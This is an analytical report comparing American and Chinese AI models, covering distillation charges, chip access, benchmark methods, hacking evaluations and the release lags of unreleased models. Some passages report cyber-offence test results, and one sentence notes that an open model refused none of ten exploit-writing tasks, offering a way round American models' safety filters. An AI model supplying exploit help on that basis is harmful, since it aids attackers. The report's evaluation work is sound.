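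GLM-5.2 did even worse than K3, but this doesn't help separate the explanations, because the US agencies accuse its developer, Z.ai, of distillation too. Its successor, GLM-5.3, is more informative because it came close to Mythos Preview in the Anthropic tests that Willison quoted. Z.ai evidently found some way to train this skill, even though American developers filter requests that involve it and Anthropic had never put Mythos Preview on general sale.

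The cyber results should therefore change an estimate of the probability of heavy distillation only a little. Suppose someone puts that probability at 50%, and K3's weak cyber score had a 90% chance of occurring with heavy distillation and a 70% chance without it. Their estimate should then rise to 56%. The 90% and 70% figures are made up, but they reflect how well the other explanations fit.

### What is known about the chips

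DeepSeek reported training its earlier models V3 and R1 on Nvidia H800 chips, using 2,048 for V3 and 512 for R1. Based on its reported chip-hours, V3 would have taken about 57 days to train. DeepSeek later acknowledged using older A100 chips for some preparatory work on R1.

For V4, DeepSeek disclosed only that it had validated its method for spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems fully support V4. Neither statement identifies the chips DeepSeek used for the main training run, since a company can test or serve a model on hardware it didn't use for training. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's model card, mentions one evaluation run on H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Moonshot evidently had access to some H20s, but it may not have trained the model on them, since an evaluation takes far fewer chips than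 training does.

Kratsios alleged in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had also used GB300s in Thailand. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, he said the company had "likely" used them to train its models, which presents the link to training as an inference. Owning restricted servers and using someone else's in another country are separate claims, and both remain allegations. They can't be checked from the weights, which contain no record of the machines that produced them.

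If Moonshot trained K3 on undisclosed chips, that would change what the model implies about export controls, though not its score or the number of operations in its training. K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a guess based on V4, pretraining took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take about 7,100 H800s 90 days at the speed DeepSeek reached when training V3, or about 1,800 GB300s if each is four times as fast. Using H800s would mean that a Chinese company built K3 with a large stock of older chips, whereas a company that relied on GB300s may struggle to build a successor if it loses access to them.

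Anthropic links the two disputes by arguing that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. That seems doubtful for simple copying. Training a model of K3's size once on the 6.8 billion tokens from the earlier example takes about 4 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 3,500 hours on a single H800. Anthropic's argument is more plausible for reinforcement learning, in which the student model must make many attempts at each task.

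### Present ability and independent ability

A benchmark score measures what a model can do on the tested tasks, even if the model learned them from a competitor's. A company choosing a coding assistant, or a government worried about hackers, should therefore treat a distilled model's abilities as real. The main caution is that copying selected skills may produce a model that does well on common tests but is weaker elsewhere.

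The same score can overstate how fast its developer would advance without a leader to copy. Suppose a Chinese model trails by five months on an index where the American frontier rises by 15 points a year. If distillation added four points to the Chinese score, that equals a little over three months of progress, and the gap would have been about eight months without it. If distillation added one point, the gap would have been just under six months. These numbers are invented, but the public evidence is compatible with almost any figure in that range.

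The difference matters most if access ends. In April, Kratsios argued that companies that build on distillation may lose their abilities as detection improves (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The three agencies have since advised American developers to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, Chinese progress should slow noticeably once such measures work, and if it does not, the officials' explanation was probably wrong. American developers can also stop distillation of a particular model by not offering it to the public.

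American developers aren't fully independent either. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. They have the Chinese developers' permission and usually the weights, so they can take much more from a Chinese model than a Chinese company can take from Claude's answers.

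## How capability tests measure the gap between released models

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about two months behind the best American models in spring 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated the gap at about eight months. Both results can be honest, because a gap in months depends on which tasks the testers include, how they combine the scores and how they match a combined score to a date.

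### From scores to months

Testers start with a record of which models solved which tasks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, converts that record into an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = *σ*(*θ* − *δ*)

where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Software looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Because it estimates difficulty as well, it can compare models that took partly different tests.

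The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), come to *e*^(*θ* − *δ*). If two models attempt the same task, *δ* cancels out, so the ratio of their odds is the same for every task. CAISI stretches its scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds. CAISI (2026) put V4 at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. It would succeed 61% of the time on a task that V4 solves 10% of the time, and 99% of the time on one that V4 solves 90% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio of the odds is probably between 11 and 18.

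Average scores make this difference look smaller, because most tests mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 has a 2% chance of solving one task, 50% for another and 98% for a third, for an average of 50%. At 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would have chances of 22%, 93% and nearly 100%, which average only 72%.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 overall, which implies about three times V4's odds of solving a given task, yet V4 beat it on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests.

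The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a similar formula for whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. It adds a slope for each benchmark, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability, so a benchmark that separates similar models well has more influence.

To measure a gap in months, testers find when the leading side first matched the follower's ability. The estimate can be badly wrong because abilities rise in jumps. In Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April, scored 149.94. The first closed model at that level was GPT-5, which scored 150.00 and was released eight months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days after GLM-5.1 and scored 151.60, just above GPT-5. The first closed model to match Kimi's score was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, so Kimi was only five months behind. A difference of less than two points, well within the margin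 of error, changed the gap by three months.

Analysts can avoid these jumps by drawing a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measuring the horizontal distance between the lines. CAISI does this with straight lines. The estimate is steadier but responds slowly if a new model breaks the trend.

All these gaps measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and a new American release doesn't change that date. The follower may need much longer than the measured gap to reach the leader's current level, and that time can only be forecast. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would take about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview.

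### CAISI's study of DeepSeek V4

CAISI tested V4 in April 2026 on nine benchmarks from five fields, giving each field equal weight. It chose the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit the results. Two of the nine used questions that were not public. One was PortBench, a test built by CAISI in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. The other was the "semi-private" set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2. A few outside companies may have seen those puzzles.

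| Benchmark (field) | Questions | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | Not public | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
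| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall ability | | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

CAISI judged V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 looked about equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released about two months before it. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the leading models by three to six months, a larger gap than its benchmarks suggested.

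Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, as the table shows. On the six public tests outside hacking, V4 beat Opus 4.6 four times and lost narrowly twice. On the other three tests, it trailed by 14 to 17 points. The mathematics tests can hardly show a gap, because every model in the table scored at least 92%. A developer that reports mostly tests like these will look close to the frontier even if it never trained its model on the questions.

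The two software tests come closest to a fair comparison of public and non-public questions. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public test and by 16 on the non-public PortBench. The larger gap on PortBench fits the suspicion that developers tune their models to well-known tests. But PortBench is also harder, and V4's score on it has an error of about five points.

The eight-month figure depends heavily on a few results. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, so it apparently accounted for a fifth of the weight. Hacking accounted for another fifth, but CAISI ran only some of the hacking tasks on V4 and estimated its results on the rest from the fitted formula.

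### Objections to the study

A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* offered two readings of these results. Either DeepSeek had tuned V4 to public benchmarks, or the US government had found that American models do best on tests that only the government can run. The commenter added that testers can skew the result by looking harder for bugs when some models fail than when others do, and said they wouldn't be surprised if a Chinese evaluation reached the opposite conclusion.

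Secret questions make the work harder to check, as they do for any held-out benchmark. The complaint is also too broad. The commenter counted CTF-Archive-Diamond as private, but CAISI has since described it as public, and the ARC puzzles don't belong to the government. CAISI had found the same pattern on public tests in late 2025, when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93% on a mathematics test where GPT-5 scored 92%, but only 40% on Cybench, a public hacking test where GPT-5 scored 74%. Chinese models can therefore look weak at long practical tasks even when the questions are public.

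CAISI's political position is a fair concern because it gives the agency little to gain from finding a small gap between American and Chinese models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and its duties under the administration's AI plan include evaluating Chinese models. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

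Still, CAISI has published results that the minister probably didn't want. In the 2025 evaluation, an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But in the V4 study, DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor on price and ability.

CAISI also tried to rule out technical mistakes. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Reproducing that score shows that CAISI was running V4 properly, but it doesn't test the agent software that CAISI used for the hacking and programming tests, where V4 did much worse. An undetected problem in that software could have made the gap look too large. The best way to check is to see whether other testers get similar results with other software.

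### What other testers found

Epoch AI has compared American and Chinese models on its index since 2023, and every frontier model in that time was American. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open and closed models on the same index. An independent comparison in spring 2026 covered 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. After its V4 study, CAISI tested a newer Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, reports four tests of programming, web research and office work.

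Other tests cover narrower abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) results on hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a hacking version of the ECI that Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a result from questions about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

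| Measurement | Date | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, US and China | 2023 to late 2025 | ECI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson, closed and open | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| Independent comparison, closed and open | Spring 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Independent comparison, closed and open | Spring 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
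| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 15 benchmarks | About 6 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | August 2026 | 4 tests of practical work | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Epoch AI, closed and open | September 2026 | Furniture photos | About 7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Epoch's averages of seven and four months cover different periods and different groups of models, so they don't mean that the gap nearly halved. Until mid-2024 many of the best open models were American, especially Meta's Llama, so open models were closer to the frontier than Chinese ones. The independent comparison found almost no difference between Chinese open models and all open models from July 2024 onwards.

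Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap may also depend on a generous rule for matching scores. If each open model is instead compared with the first closed model that scored at least as high, the gap is eight months for GLM-5.1, five for Kimi K2.6 and nearly six for Kimi K2.5, which came out in January.

The independent comparison set a threshold at about every five percentage points on each benchmark and measured the time between the first closed model to pass it and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. This method needs no theory of ability, but it does require scores for every important model. Where a score was missing, the researchers had to judge whether it would have changed the measured gap, and they left most of those judgements to Claude Opus 4.7.

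The contrast between private and public benchmarks is the comparison's most useful result because it comes from people outside government and matches the contrast within CAISI's study. Developers of open models may be training them on the public questions, by accident or on purpose, or training them heavily on similar tasks. But the private tests could exaggerate the gap. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the type of task could explain part of the contrast, and OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, which counted as private.

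CAISI's estimate of the gap was two months shorter for GLM-5.2 than for V4, but the two studies used different tests. The GLM-5.2 study didn't include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the model. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, and Cloutier and colleagues, using different tests, also found that GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. This close agreement between a government agency and a private research firm makes deliberate bias by CAISI less likely.

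### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

These sources disagree about whether the gap is growing. In the independent comparison, it was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards on both private and public benchmarks. Epoch AI's estimate rose from an average of three months in October 2025 to four months, which also suggests that the gap grew slightly. AISI found that the gap in hacking shrank, after open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025.

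Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles. An American company makes an advance, such as o1's step-by-step reasoning, and stays ahead until others work out how to copy it. By their count, open models in each era have caught up with the first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era. R1's May 2025 update took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview, and Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to catch up with Claude Opus 4.5.

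That trend is based on only three eras and depends on which model is chosen to start each one. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests. If the latest era starts with GPT-5.2, catching up took six months instead of 4.8, and the catch-up times fit a halving pattern much less closely. The measure also covers only the first model of each era, so an open model can catch Opus 4.5 sooner than its predecessors caught o1-preview and still be far behind the models Anthropic and OpenAI have released since.

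Percentages are even harder to interpret than months, because a small percentage can correspond to a long delay. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that DeepSeek's September release had cut the gap from 9% in May to about 3%. It also cited Stanford's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March. Epoch's average gap of eight points was only 5% of GPT-5.5's score of 158, but it equaled the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

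### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 changed many people's minds about the gap in July 2026. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models lag US ones by six to eight months. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, 24 of them for vision or agentic work. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

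Whether K3 really caught up depends on the yardstick. The table gives scaling01's calculations, except in the first and last rows.

| Yardstick | Kimi K3's gap |
|---|---|
| Practical-work tests of Cloutier and colleagues | Apparently none |
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
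| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Judgement in thezvi, in *On Kimi K3* | At least 4 months, probably about 6 |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short programming problems, which are K3's strengths. scaling01 used K3's score on that index to predict an ECI of 158.3, based on the usual relationship between the two indexes. The preliminary ECI, calculated from actual test results, was 2.8 points lower, at 155.5. OpenAI's ECI scores were rising by about 14 points a year, so the difference equals more than two months of progress at that rate.

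Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 for benchmarks rather than more general ability. He works for a competitor, but Cloutier and colleagues had a similar experience. K3 may have scored higher than Fable 5 on their tests, but they preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic supplies with it. thezvi also notes that Moonshot's scores all come from K3's maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests.

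The hacking tests were much less favourable to K3. UK AISI and CAISI ran ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

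The two institutes also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded six and seven times. K3's one success shows that it can break into a small, weakly defended network, though its average shows that it can't do so dependably.

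Distillation is one possible explanation for this unevenness. The institutes' overall hacking score for K3 is less certain than their scores for other models because it is based only on ExploitBench.

### Estimates since the autumn releases

The newest estimate that includes the autumn models puts the gap at three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The estimate covers only models with published weights, so it omits Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max. It agrees fairly well with other measures based on familiar tests, such as a Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

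The American frontier also kept moving. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that by 23 October Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch can revise a score when it adds test results or refits the index, even if the model hasn't changed. If scores rise steadily by 14 to 18 points a year, two points equal six or seven weeks of progress, so differences of a month between ECI estimates mean little.

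Rankings also differ by subject. GPT-6 Astra had a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. A Chinese model's gap is therefore measured against a different American model in each subject.

American companies have been releasing better models faster, so a gap of the same number of months can cover more progress than before. thezvi wrote of K3 that the gap was shorter but "the months are denser now". For someone who needs the best model available today, the difference in scores therefore matters as well as the delay.

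For released models in late 2026, the evidence best supports a gap of three to four months on popular public tests and about six to eight months on private or less familiar ones. The longer range is less current because Epoch's hacking and furniture results both came out before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. A strong result for that model on private tests would justify a smaller estimate. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that export controls and measures against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, but this forecast shouldn't count as evidence about the present gap.

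### How open weights affect the tests

Outsiders can repeat an old test on the same open model, whereas a closed model may have changed or been withdrawn. Testers can also run an open model on their own machines, so its developer never sees the questions. CAISI did this with the DeepSeek and Z.ai models, but it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. Private questions are therefore better protected from Chinese developers than from American ones. This could inflate American scores if a company kept the questions and trained on them, although contracts with business customers usually forbid it.

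Small mistakes in running an open model lower its score. Testers who can't host a large model themselves often send their questions to a hosting company, whose version may have subtle faults. For the mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. To check that the compression did little harm, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

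A determined user who has a model's weights can retrain it for a particular job or build software that compensates for its weaknesses. Official testers seldom have time for this. AISI says it probably underestimates open models slightly because it didn't try to get the best performance from them. Closed models also lose some performance when CAISI runs every model in the same basic agent software, because Anthropic and OpenAI tune their models to work with their own tools.

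A fixed token budget can also hide an advantage of cheap models. AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens for an attack on its simulated network, which at the developers' own prices cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times. The extra runs would help only with steps that V4-Pro sometimes gets right.

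When an ordinary customer runs a hacking test on a closed model, the result partly reflects the developer's safety filters. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these filters off, which requires the developers' cooperation. Independent researchers without such access can measure the full hacking ability of a Chinese open model but not of an American closed one, so they may underestimate the gap.

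For someone planning an attack, however, a model's full ability matters less than what it will do when asked. When CAISI tested the models as their developers supply them, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks. A user who can't get past an American model's filters might therefore get more help with hacking from a model that is months behind.

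## Unreleased and restricted models in the United States

Tests of released models put the American lead at three to eight months in late 2026, depending on the test. American developers also have models that outside testers can't access, and the public usually knows little more than that these models exist. Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case because Anthropic published a system card for it, although it did not offer the model for general sale.

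### From internal use to general release

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, it arranged a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before opening the model widely to staff, in case it damaged the company's own systems. The review found no reason to stop, and Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February 2026.

Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic decided to offer it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. According to a footnote in the card, the company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

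The public first heard of the model by accident, when Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* on 26 March that Anthropic had left descriptions of it in a publicly accessible data store. The company then confirmed that "early access customers" were already trying the model. It announced the partner programme on 7 April. On 28 May it said that better safeguards would soon let it sell models of this level to everyone, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). It released Fable 5 on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

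| Date (2026) | Event | Days since staff first had the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early version to staff | 0 |
| 26 March | Leak; some customers already have access | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces access for selected partners | 42 |
| 28 May | Anthropic promises general release within weeks | 93 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general sale | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 108 |

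Mythos Preview's level of ability therefore took about three and a half months to go from internal use to general sale, though Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, and puts the two at 160 and about 161 on the ECI.

Both ends of the interval are a little uncertain. The version that staff received in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later tested. If the finished model existed only from 7 April, the wait was two months. The end date is uncertain because customers lost access to Fable 5 after three days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and it could comply only by switching the model off for everyone.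 The Moonshot employee who answered the distillation charge dated Fable 5's public release to 1 July, which may be when access returned. Counting from February to that date makes the wait a little over four months.

The models released in the spring showed none of this. On 24 February the best released model on the ECI was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 156.6. Mythos Preview was more than four points higher, if the early version was as good as the final one. At 14 to 18 points a year, that is three or four months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, nine days after the partner programme began, and by Anthropic's calculation it was only about one point above the trend of the company's earlier releases. The line scaling01 fitted to Anthropic's models rises by 18.1 points a year without Mythos Preview and by 25 with it.

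A release closes most of the gap between a company's internal and public models, which then grows until the next release. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5, as the most capable model it had trained. If that was accurate, the company's public and internal frontiers were almost level that month, apart from the skills that Fable's safeguards block. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the next pair as the same model with different safeguards.

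### Other unreleased models

The gap between internal and released models began to grow again within weeks. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which covers the period up to 15 July, describes two internal models. Model 1 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 was somewhat better, and staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release Model 2 and said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell.

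How much better Model 2 was depends on the measure. It led by only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress, on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. thezvi suspects that Anthropic trained Model 2 for internal work without trying to improve the general skills that the index measures. Anthropic admitted it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

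Fable 5.1 went on sale in September with an ECI of 164, four points above Fable 5. Anthropic's index isn't identical to Epoch's, but if a point is worth roughly the same on both, customers had a model that beat Model 2 on the general measure within about two months. Model 2 may have kept its lead on the research test, but no comparable score for Fable 5.1 is public.

Kaplan's December charts included three more internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 describes the November model as a marked improvement on Fable 5.2 in pretraining loss and overall ability. Fable 5.2 had been on sale for less than a month when Kaplan published the charts. By then the August model had gone unreleased for at least three months, though it may be another exploratory version that nobody meant to sell.

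In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company said it didn't plan to release that level of mathematical ability for several months, and it launched GPT-5, a different model, less than three weeks later. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss includes an unreleased model from November 2026, which Cotra and Denain plotted separately and left out of their trend lines.

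The most impressive evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these research problems without much human help. In November, according to 新智元's *突发！证明黎曼猜想之后，Anthropic未发布AI模型强到令人恐惧* (2026), Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased "research version" of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

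Outsiders can check a proof even if they can't use the model that found it, so these results establish that both companies had internal models with extraordinary mathematical ability. They are weaker evidence of how far those models were ahead of the released ones. Measuring that gap would require giving a released model the same problems, prompts and computing budget. A model that wins prizes with a huge computing budget may also be too slow or expensive to be much use to the company's engineers in everyday work.

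Insiders' warnings are harder to assess. 新智元 relays an Axios report that more than twenty people familiar with internal tests considered the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models unsafe to release. Rahmoune (2026), in *Anthropic et OpenAI alertent*, reported much the same on the same day, probably from the same story, so this shouldn't count as independent confirmation. That is a lot of people for an anonymous report, and their warning fits what the companies have disclosed. But a model can be unsafe to release because it is unreliable or good at hacking, even if it isn't far ahead at everything. 新智元 also repeats a blogger's prediction that Anthropic's next models will bring a bigger leap than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The prediction comes without a score and deserves very little weight.

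### How long American developers usually wait

Mythos Preview may be unusual. The table lists other waits, measured from different starting points. "Testers" means an outside organisation had a version of the model by that date, so its developer must have had one by then too.

| Model | Earliest dated sign of it | General release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining finished, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
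| o1 | Prototype existed, November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| GPT-4o | Testers, early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| GPT-5 | Testers, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Testers, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Testers, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Testers, 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 days |
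| Mythos-level ability | Staff use, 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 105 days |

The first two rows come from *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The testers' dates come from miclchen's list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled the list and a human spot-checked it, so individual dates could be wrong.

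The date when testers received a model can be much later than the date when the model first existed. METR received o1-preview nine days before its release, but OpenAI had a prototype of this kind of model about ten months before the launch. The date in the GPT-4 row is too early, because a model that has just finished pretraining still needs months of further training and testing before it becomes a product. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic released versions of the model in June and October 2024, so the implied wait between training and release is two to nine months, depending on which version Amodei meant and when in that period the training took place.

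Buck and Anders think the wait before release has become shorter because competition now pushes companies to release models soon after finishing and evaluating them. They also think OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. They estimate that working inside an AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the staff they asked gave similar answers. This figure covers more than the release lag, since it includes knowledge of safety techniques and company politics. It would still be surprising for insiders to give such a low number if they were using models a year ahead of the public's.

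The post dates from when Anthropic still had no plans to release Mythos. Buck and Anders also describe how the trend could reverse. A company confident of its lead, perhaps because its own models are speeding up its research, has less reason to hurry a release. Some of this seems to have happened during 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability. In July, scaling01 had already argued that Kimi K3 looked so close to the frontier partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models amid legal uncertainty. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both came out by late October, which suggests the companies were delaying models more than withholding them permanently.

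A reasonable guess is that an ordinary flagship model is released one to two months after staff get it, because outside tests alone take two to four weeks and staff normally have the model before those tests begin. For a model that alarms its developer or the government, three to four months is more realistic.

### Correcting the gap for release lags

Moving each side's release date back by its own lag changes the public gap from *g* to *g* + *a* − *c*, where *a* is the American lag and *c* is the Chinese lag.

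Suppose a Chinese model matched Fable 5 and went on sale on 9 November 2026, five months after Fable 5. If its developer's staff had already used it for one month, the gap by completion would be 5 + 3.5 − 1 = 7.5 months, using the Mythos lag of three and a half months. This matches the 227 days from 24 February to 9 October.

The table keeps the public gap at five months and changes the two lags.

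| American lag | Chinese lag 0.5 months | Chinese lag 1 month | Chinese lag 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 months | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 3.5 months | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

An error of one month in either lag changes the estimated gap by one month. If the public gap and the American lag are each uncertain by 1.5 months and the Chinese lag by one month, and the errors are independent, the estimate is uncertain by about 2.3 months, which is too much to justify reporting it to the nearest week.

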